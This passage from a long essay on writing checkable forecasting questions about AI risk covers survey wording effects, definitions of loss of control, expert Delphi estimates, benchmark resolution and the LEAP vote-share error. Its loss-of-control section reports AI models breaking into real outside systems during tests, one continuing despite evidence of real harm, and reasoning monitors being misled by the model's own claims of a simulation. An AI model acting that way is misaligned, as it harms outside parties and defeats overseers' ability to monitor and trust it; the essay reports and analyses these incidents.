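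Waiting will not show which answer was better, because people who gave either one expect humanity to survive the century.

The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the examples alone might have produced most of the drop, even with answers in percent. It also tested only members of the public. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The answers give this some support, because the superforecasters were evidently willing to enter very small numbers. Half of them put extinction from AI at 0.38% or lower although the tournament asked for percentages, and the group's highest answer was about 100 billion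 times its lowest answer above zero.

AI researchers are a different group, and AI Impacts gives several reasons to think their 5% doesn't really stand for a tiny number. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it would be odd if those answers were all mistakes too. Grace also knew of only one experiment that had found the effect. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

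The first argument rules out rounding, but people may still have had no number in mind and taken one from the scale. The last argument is weak because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who worry about AI tend to think about it more. The point about higher answers is the most persuasive. A researcher who says 30% is unlikely to mean one in a million, whatever the format, and such answers are common enough to pull the mean to three times the median. It remains unclear whether the format influenced those who answered between 1% and 5%.

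AI Impacts could use its next survey to test whether estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is asked. Four versions of the general question would be enough, with answers in percent or in odds, and with or without examples of rare events. The three extinction questions drew 2,637 answers in 2023, and the same number would give about 660 for each version.

### What counts as losing control

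The answer to the control question depends on what "inability to control" means, which the wording leaves to the respondent. Several events in 2026 show how much the definition matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet. In each run, one model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

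The models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real. One eventually realized that they were and stopped its attack. Another knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of that case with stronger hints, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm but continued anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

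A survey author could reasonably define loss of control in any of the following ways, and the incidents would not always count.

| Definition of loss of control | Do the incidents count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system does harm outside the limits its operators intended | Yes | The models entered outsiders' systems in tests that Anthropic meant to keep offline |
| An AI system breaks an explicit instruction | Doubtful | The prompts said there was no internet access, but never said which systems were off limits |
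| An AI system works to escape oversight or correction | No, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task |
| People cannot stop or correct an AI system and have no clear way to regain control | No | The runs ended, and Anthropic went on to tighten its safeguards |

Loss of control has already happened under the broadest of these definitions, so a forecaster should give it a probability of 100%. The same forecaster, with the same beliefs about AI, might give it 2% for the next ten years under the strictest definition.

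The definition based on escaping oversight is the hardest to apply because it seems to require knowing what the model was trying to do. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. In effect, the model would have escaped oversight, but it is unclear whether it was trying to. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. A question about escaping oversight would have to specify whether the effect is enough or whether someone must also establish intent, and if so, who.

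Anthropic changed how it classified the first three incidents within weeks. In July it called them "closer to operational failures", because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the incidents showed misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. A forecast question on whether a developer would report misaligned behavior in these tests could have resolved differently in August and in September. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate independently, and METR may classify the events differently again.

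Counting incidents is simpler than classifying them, but the count depends on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else of similar severity. A forecast of the number of such incidents in the first half of 2026 would have been scored against three at the end of July and four in September, although no new incident had occurred. Outsiders cannot repeat the search without Anthropic's cooperation, so the answer has to come from the company that had the incidents.

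### Harm over the next five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of ESPAI's worst problems: questions with no date, and outcomes that would leave no one to check them. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do in the five years to September 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

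For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. Participants did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

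The study passes the check on dates. It also passes the one on observers, because billions of people would survive a disaster that kills a million and could record it.

Its definitions are weaker. Deaths and dollars can be counted, but the scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, where people would have to argue about whether the damage had reached the top level. The equivalences are also rough. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion implies $100,000 per death, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not match across areas.

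The dollar scale also has a gap, because severe harm ends at $10 billion and catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. Pilot testing had shown that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so the team raised the threshold for catastrophe to avoid counting them as catastrophic. As a result, someone who expects $10 billion of damage a year for five years has no level for the $50 billion total.

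The harm must also belong to one of the 24 risks, and these overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Another risk, "competitive dynamics", covers developers who race each other and release unsafe systems. Anyone killed as a result would presumably die from something else on the list, such as a cyberattack. So even with an exact death count, an analyst in 2030 might not know which forecast to score.

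The check on sources also fails, because no statistical agency records deaths and losses by type of AI risk. Someone would have to compile the totals and decide how much of each loss to attribute to AI.

The remaining check is whether the answer relies on what "could" be done. The experts estimated harm that will occur, which is an improvement on feasibility. But each estimate assumes one of two scenarios, and the real world may follow neither. The business-as-usual scenario excludes any additional measures against AI risks. Read literally, that condition has already failed, because Anthropic added monitoring and imposed new requirements on its testing partners after its incidents. A looser reading would allow such measures, but then someone must decide how many would end business as usual. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the pragmatic mitigations scenario short,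 and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Unless people can tell which scenario occurred, they won't know which set of forecasts to score.

The answer format may also have raised the numbers. Dividing 100 points among five boxes encourages people to put something in each, and an even split gives 20 points to catastrophe. The highest mean for any risk was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. Nobody has tested how the panel would have answered in odds. The published figures are also means, which a few very worried people can pull upward. In ESPAI's general question the mean was three times the median, so the study's mean of 10% is not directly comparable to ESPAI's median of 5%.

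"Catastrophe" means different things in different studies. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave AI catastrophe a chance of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but the XPT counted only events that killed about 800 million people or more. A disaster with two million deaths would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but fall far below the XPT's threshold. This must explain some of the difference in the forecasts. Who answered probably matters as well, because participants rated only the risks they specialized in, and specialists may be more worried than others.

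The study also leaves out the number that would be easiest to check, the chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating it from the separate figures because the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 leading risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. Five years without a catastrophe would be surprising if the risks were independent, but expected if they were that closely correlated. One extra question about whether any AI catastrophe would occur by September 2030 would have removed that doubt, and nobody would have needed to decide which of the 24 risks caused it.

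## Rewriting a question so that an observation settles it

A question about AI risk usually begins as a worry, such as whether people will lose control of AI. Rewriting the question so that an observation can settle it requires a series of choices, and each leaves out part of the original worry.

Some organizations rewrite questions in bulk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does this. One agent reads a news article or company report and proposes rough questions, which are clear in general meaning but worded too loosely to settle. Another rewrites each question with precise rules. Others rate the result for quality, ambiguity, and whether a web search can find the answer. The system rewrote 14,073 rough questions and kept 1,499, roughly one in nine.

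Unlike a news article, the phrase "loss of control" doesn't describe an event, so a survey author has to identify the decision that the answer should inform before choosing an event to ask about.

### Loss of control, step by step

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would make AI companies prove every year that they can shut down their AI agents. Its members want to know how likely a failed shutdown is. This law concerns the strictest of the previous section's four definitions of loss of control, in which people cannot stop a system.

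The author then lists events that would bear on the decision, and who would record them.

| Event | Who would record it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system breaks into outside computers | The developer or the victim | It happened several times in 2026, so few forecasters would doubt that it will happen again |
| An AI system copies itself to outside computers against instructions | The developer or the owner of the computers | The copy may be harmless and easy to delete |
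| An AI system keeps running after its operator tries to stop it | The operator | The operator may keep quiet |
| A regulator orders a shutdown and cannot enforce it | The regulator or a court | The company may be defying the order while the AI does nothing unusual |

The failed shutdown is the best choice because it is what the law is meant to prevent and forecasters can reasonably disagree about it. It still needs a time threshold. Twenty-four hours falls between a ten-minute delay, which may be an ordinary software fault, and a year of running against the operator's wishes, which is so extreme that most forecasters would answer close to zero.

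Edge cases take the most work. A good way to find them is to imagine what someone who bet on the other answer would argue. In a discussion of forecasting questions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked whether an "AI-created song" included a human composition sung by an AI, or a song with a few AI-generated loops in the background. The reader's estimate ranged from 5% to about 80% depending on the answer.

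A full text for the shutdown question might read:

> Will a report published by June 30, 2029 state that, at some time in 2027 or 2028, an AI system kept acting for at least 24 hours after its operator first tried to stop it? An AI system is software in which a machine-learning model chooses the actions, and its operator is the organization that was running it when the events began. The operator tries to stop the system when someone with the authority to do so orders a shutdown of every copy, or cuts off the system's computers or accounts. The system keeps acting if any copy, including one it made itself, sends messages, runs programs or moves equipment. The report must be public and must come from the operator, the system's developer, a government body, or an outside evaluator with access to the records. It must state how long the system kept acting, or give times from which a reader can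 work this out. The reason for the failure does not matter, so a faulty off switch counts. Time after the operator withdraws the order does not count. The event does not count if someone outside the operator's authority deliberately kept the system running, or if every copy stayed on computers set up for a test. If no such report appears by the deadline, the answer is No. If reports conflict, or someone disputes a term, three judges named before the question opens will decide by majority, using only published reports.

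The text does fairly well on the five checks. A clairvoyant would need little clarification of the definition, although some readers might not expect it to include a trading program that ignored its off switch over a weekend. The text specifies who may report the event, but this is weaker than specifying a single dataset because someone has to choose to publish. It gives one date for the event and another for the report. It concerns what a system did rather than what it could do. People would almost certainly still be around to read the report after a 24-hour failure.

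Because the question is about a report, forecasters have to allow for secrecy, just as they would have to allow for labs that never demonstrate a laundry robot.

Authors can also test a draft question on past events before sending it out. The four Claude incidents of 2026 would not count, because the problem was where the models went, not a failure to stop them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists further cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, including visa forms Claude submitted on a real government website and a false homicide tip it sent to the Philadelphia police. These wouldn't count either. If the author thinks any of these cases should count, the draft needs changing.

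The question's wording still leaves out part of the worry. If an AI system persuaded its operator never to try to stop it, the question would resolve No, even though that system would be further out of control than one with a broken off switch. The parliament can accept this because its law is about shutdowns, but a survey of the risk of human disempowerment would need other questions too.

### What there is to observe

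Most checkable questions about AI rely on one of five kinds of observable quantity.

| Observable | Who produces it | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The test's author or the AI's developer | Ability on a fixed set of problems | Depends on the test set-up |
| Time horizon | METR | How long a software task a model can complete | Large uncertainty for the best models |
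| Revenue, hiring and investment | Companies and statistical agencies | How much people use AI and pay for it | Has many causes besides AI |
| Incident reports | Mostly the developer | Misbehavior or harm that occurred | Depends on searching and on willingness to publish |
| Risk rating | The developer | Dangerous abilities, by the developer's own standard | The developer can change the scale |

Benchmarks are the easiest to forecast and look the most exact, but a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that presents the test and passes back the model's answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out the goal. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, and 99.9% with one suited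 to OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", quotes scores of 70.3% and 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecast that some model would pass 90% by the end of 2026 could resolve either way unless the question named the harness.

The comparison with people also needs a definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the environments. It defines the human baseline for each level as the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up on a level do not affect its baseline.

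A time horizon is closer to everyday work. METR timed software engineers on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks many times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics. In METR's original method, the probability p that a model completes a task that takes people t minutes follows

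log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For GPT-4 it was about 4 minutes.

The result is an estimate from a fitted curve. The human times behind it came from about four attempts per task, except for the 29% of the 228 tasks where METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, so extending a straight line through the early points may mislead a forecaster.

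METR warns against reading the time horizon as a general measure. METR (2026) found horizons for visual computer tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and estimated one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. So a question about time horizons should specify the kind of task, the success rate, the version of METR's test suite, and whether the published point estimate decides the answer. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so the interval would have neither confirmed nor ruled out a horizon above 24 hours.

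In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to forecast the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who had a year of experience or less. The share had fallen from 15% in 2023 to about 7%. A dataset can settle the forecast, but it cannot show whether AI caused the decline. Some panelists expected companies to use AI for entry-level work, while others pointed to the wider economy, and both groups could give the same number.

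Even revenue depends on how it is counted. Axios (October 2026), in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported", explained that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A question asked in September about whether OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $60 billion would have had two defensible answers.

The worked question uses incident reports because they come closest to the harm that people worry about, but their counts can rise because someone searched harder, as Anthropic's did in 2026. Risk ratings are the developer's judgment, made before any harm occurs, of what a model could do. They appeal to survey authors because they give an early warning with a definite label, but the label is the developer's opinion, so the forecaster is in effect predicting a company's decision.

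### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

The best-known attempt to turn AGI into something checkable is a question on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it in January 2020. The original wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, requires a single system that can do all of the following:

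- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest in which judges chatted with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big");
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
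- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A public demonstration settles the question, as does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts of his choosing vote.

In 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast among about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters was September 3, 2027. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median had hardly moved since October 2025, when it was October 17, 2027.

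Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considered every criterion met except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to meet every criterion, although a later model could presumably pass all three of these tests.

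Whether an AI has passed the Turing test is harder to settle than the list suggests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, and they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. In the Loebner finals, each judge questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes per round, and a program had to fool half the judges to win a silver medal. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. By the Loebner standard, five minutes is too short to settle the question. The SAT criterion has a different problem, because only a developer knows how many SAT exams its training data contains.

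The wording is fairly checkable, but a yes would not mean AGI in the ordinary sense. A system that could only chat, resolve pronouns, do school mathematics and play one old video game would meet the criteria, but it couldn't hold down a job. A real system that met them would probably be able to do much more, because the general-purpose models closest to meeting them already write software and prove theorems. But those other abilities would then be the reason to call it AGI, and the four tests would have added little. The tests are also less informative than they were in 2020, when a program that passed all of them would have seemed likely to have broad intelligence. Developers have since reached several of the thresholds with language models that still can't do many ordinary jobs.

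Metaculus's harder question on general AI replaces most of the tests. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, it requires a tougher Turing test, the assembly of a complicated model car, and high scores on MMLU (academic questions) and APPS (programming problems). In 2026, the median forecast was November 2030. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review published by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most office work might fail because assembling the model car requires robotics, which lags behind. But no criterion requires long projects or new scientific ideas, and an AI could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

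Leaving the term undefined avoids such complaints but makes the claim impossible to check. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so nothing could refute Huang's statement, even though it is about something people care about. A forecast on the Atari game could be refuted next year, but few people care about the game for its own sake. A question author has to decide how much validity to give up to make a question resolvable, and can recover some by asking about abilities closer to the decision at hand. A labor ministry, for example, might ask what share of a sample of real freelance jobs clients will accept from an AI without human corrections.

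### When the source fails

A well-written question can still end without an answer. AI Digest's 2025 survey used OpenAI's risk ratings as outcomes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and the survey asked for the probability that each rating would rise during the year. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the results with AI Digest and others, reported these outcomes:

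| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, so nobody could say whether its rating would have risen, and forecasters went unscored whether they had said 5% or 90%. An outside group could have gone on measuring persuasion, but the question depended on a label that one company controlled.

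The author could have planned for this in two ways. The question could have resolved No unless OpenAI published a "high" rating by the end of the year. That would always produce an answer, but forecasters would have to estimate the chance that OpenAI would drop the category, which has little to do with how persuasive its models are. Alternatively, judges could have applied the old definition to whatever evidence was public. That would keep the question more focused on persuasion, but it would take more effort and the judges might disagree.

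Sources can also end. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on a contest last held in 2019, and it resolved as "Ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI remained usable after the prize ended because it requires a test of the same type, not the medal itself. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and METR may skip some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A forecast of the longest horizon on METR's chart at the end of 2026 might therefore be scored on a model from the spring.

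Other sources keep publishing but change what they measure. OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks and one of the survey's benchmarks, got a major update in July 2025 that changed most of its tasks, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. Epoch AI first gave the year-end score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the starting figure of about 25% came from OpenAI's own testing and the final figure from Epoch AI's, so part of the measured change over the year came from the change of tester. Epoch AI's scores tend to be lower, and its best result for OpenAI's o3 model was 18.7%. The final score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, covered only five of the seven tasks.

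A test can also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long, which explains much of the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Faulty problems can also put a less obvious limit on scores. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, are faulty, so whether a model reaches 98% might depend on those problems.

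Scores on small tests also move in large steps. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change over time. The median LEAP expert had forecast 14% for the end of 2026. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each further problem would add almost seven percentage points.

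Developers have a stake in many of these results. They choose which scores to publish and which harness to recommend, and a high risk rating can bring unwelcome attention. Some of AI Digest's forecasters expected companies to hold back good results on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, because such results would look dangerous. Companies reported them anyway, and Epoch AI thinks the forecasters overestimated this reluctance. But one year's results cannot show that a company would be equally open about a result that might delay a product. Where possible, a question should accept results from outside evaluators as well as from the developer.

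Forecasting platforms annul questions they cannot settle. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate at about 8% on Metaculus, where people write and edit the questions with care. A human expert checked 100 questions from their own system and found that 3 needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped the data series for one, and the permitted sources had never published the figure for the other two. That implies a rate of about 4%, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, so their questions may be no better than Metaculus's. The AI agents that settled the questions caught only one of the three cases and gave the other two a yes or a no, so a low annulment rate can result from careless checking as well as from good questions.

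A company is more likely to rewrite its risk scale, and a test author to replace the test's problems, in a year when AI is changing fast. If analysts drop the questions affected by these changes, they disproportionately lose evidence about the years that matter most.

### Several questions instead of one

It is often better to write several questions that depend on different sources than to keep polishing one. If each of five questions had an independent 8% chance of annulment, all five would fail about three times in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, because one revision to OpenAI's risk ratings could annul all five questions if they were all about those ratings.

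Asking about a variety of outcomes also helps with validity. Epoch AI describes a disagreement between two forecasters, Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Someone who expects AGI late can still expect fast progress on benchmarks if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. That person and someone who expects AGI soon might give identical forecasts for every test score but very different ones for revenue or employment. A survey that asked only about benchmarks would miss their disagreement.

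Similar questions add less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten outcomes are equally correlated at 0.5, their average is only as informative as the average of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent outcomes. Scores on ten programming tests are probably correlated at least that strongly. LEAP's fourth wave instead asked about a programming test, hiring, company value per employee and the electrical capacity of large data centers. These are linked too, but a fall in the stock market could cut company values while test scores kept rising.

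The rule for combining several signs matters as much as the signs. Metaculus requires all four criteria at once, so the date depends on the slowest one, which may be an Atari game that no leading lab has a reason to play. AGI Society describes an alternative by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Under their rule, one neglected or badly worded task can't hold up the answer. If each criterion or task independently has a 90% chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting all four of Metaculus's criteria is 0.9⁴, or 66%, while the chance of meeting at least eight of the ten tasks is 93%.

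A larger set of questions takes respondents longer to answer, and the author must choose weights to combine the answers into a single headline figure. Readers may also pick out whichever answers suit them. The author can limit this by publishing the questions and any rule for combining the answers before the forecasts come in. Whether a question is worth including depends partly on how much its answer would change a forecaster's mind about the larger risk, which analysts can estimate.

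## Letting a panel or a named person decide the answer

The shutdown question in the previous section leaves disputes to three judges, and Metaculus's question on weakly general AI handles them in much the same way. A survey author can also let judges decide the whole answer, so that forecasters predict the judges' verdict. This is called intersubjective resolution, because agreement among people takes the place of a measurement.

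Howard's clairvoyant could not say whether "AGI" will exist without first asking what the term means, but could say how many of a hundred named researchers will agree that it exists if asked in December 2040. Asking about the researchers' answers gives the question a source and a date. The question can even be about what machines "could" do, because the researchers can judge that for themselves. But forecasters then have to predict the researchers' judgments as well as the technology, so a forecaster who correctly foresees every technical development may still score badly because the researchers saw those developments differently.

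A question can also leave its judges much less to decide, so that forecasters have less to guess about them. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must first report a solution. Five mathematicians from the field then vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI.

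### One named judge

The XPT of 2022 asked when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the median probabilities:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

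The domain experts' median forecast was 9% and the superforecasters' was 1%, but there were only five domain experts, so their median is one person's answer. All the forecasts date from October 2022 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Naming a single judge keeps the question short but makes the answer depend on one person's definition, mood and lifespan. The superforecasters placed more than half of their probability between 2050 and 2100, when Bostrom, born in 1973, would be between 77 and 127. They must have counted on a substitute judge or answered as if the question were about AGI itself.

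Some evidence suggests that forecasters answer differently when asked whether Bostrom will affirm AGI than when asked about AGI itself. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that transforms the world as profoundly. The median of 78 superforecasters was 13%, whereas a smaller group of them had given 20.5% to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. They may have expected him to recognize AGI well before machines could replace every worker. But the follow-up survey offered no reward for accuracy, and most of its respondents had not answered the Bostrom question, so the comparison cannot show how much the judge mattered.

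### The LEAP scenario question

A panel does not depend on one person. In its first wave in summer 2025, LEAP described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. In the "rapid" one, no human freelancer can outperform it, and AI can also write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and fix the plumbing in any home. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

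LEAP then asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. In December 2030 the institute will put that choice to the panel, or to a similar one if LEAP no longer exists, and score the forecasts against the vote.

The experts forecast the share of votes each scenario would receive, and their average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In their report, published on November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues described the 23% as a probability, writing that the average expert thought "there is a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. A vote share is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win the election.

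That comparison comes from *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post by Yarrow Bouchard (2025), who added this objection to it on November 20. The blogger titotal then raised it with the institute. By December 2 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the best match. It made the same change in its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

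### From belief to vote share

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), titotal distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the last of these questions. The original report described the second in a footnote, and its main text presented the results as answers to the first.

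Because panels make mistakes, the chance that a panel will call progress rapid can differ from the chance that progress will be rapid. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Even if the panel were wrong only 10% of the time in either case, the chance would be 28%.

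For the vote share, suppose that the panel has 57 members, and that the expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues say that they score single-number answers by squared error, which a forecaster minimizes by giving the average of the possible outcomes. That average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes, which is 37% of the panel. Absolute error would instead reward the median outcome, which is 13 votes, or 23%. (The post gives 35% and 20%, which are slightly off.)

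The match between that last 23% and the expert's belief is an accident, as other beliefs show:

| Belief in rapid progress | Chance of a "rapid" verdict | Best vote share, squared error | Best vote share, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 29% | 23% |
| 23% | 36% | 37% | 23% |
| 40% | 48% | 48% | 23% |
| 60% | 62% | 61% | 86% |

Readers can't infer from the published average what the experts believed about AI, because experts with very different beliefs could give the same answer. Under squared error, an expert who took this view of the panel and answered 23% would have to think rapid progress almost impossible, because the 13 mistaken votes alone make up 23%. An expert who expected the panel to be unanimous and right would also answer 23% if they thought rapid progress was 23% likely.

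Bouchard's other analogy shows when the original wording would have been fair. It asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano in Iceland has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on the facts, so Bouchard reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. That is the best answer under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the forecaster's own probability. So a vote share can stand in for a probability if the judges are sure to be unanimous and correct, and if forecasters know they are scored by squared error and answer accordingly.

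Neither condition is likely to hold here. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, said that some people already thought in 2025 that AI had reached the slow scenario. Bouchard, in a comment under titotal's post, gave that scenario less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reached by the end of 2030. People who disagree that much about the same description will probably still disagree when they vote in 2030.

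Many respondents probably never did this arithmetic. The scenarios filled about three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, commented on Bouchard's post that he had mistaken the vote share for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. If the report's text and footnote mixed up the three questions, other respondents probably did too, so correcting the report could not fully fix the data. LEAP dropped another question, on AI in classrooms, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

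Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario, "slow", includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. This might have led respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers a world that falls short of the slow scenario. This solves the problem for the vote, but the list may still have influenced the forecasts. Asking a random half of the panel a version with a "little or no progress" option would test that.

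### Why the institute asks about votes

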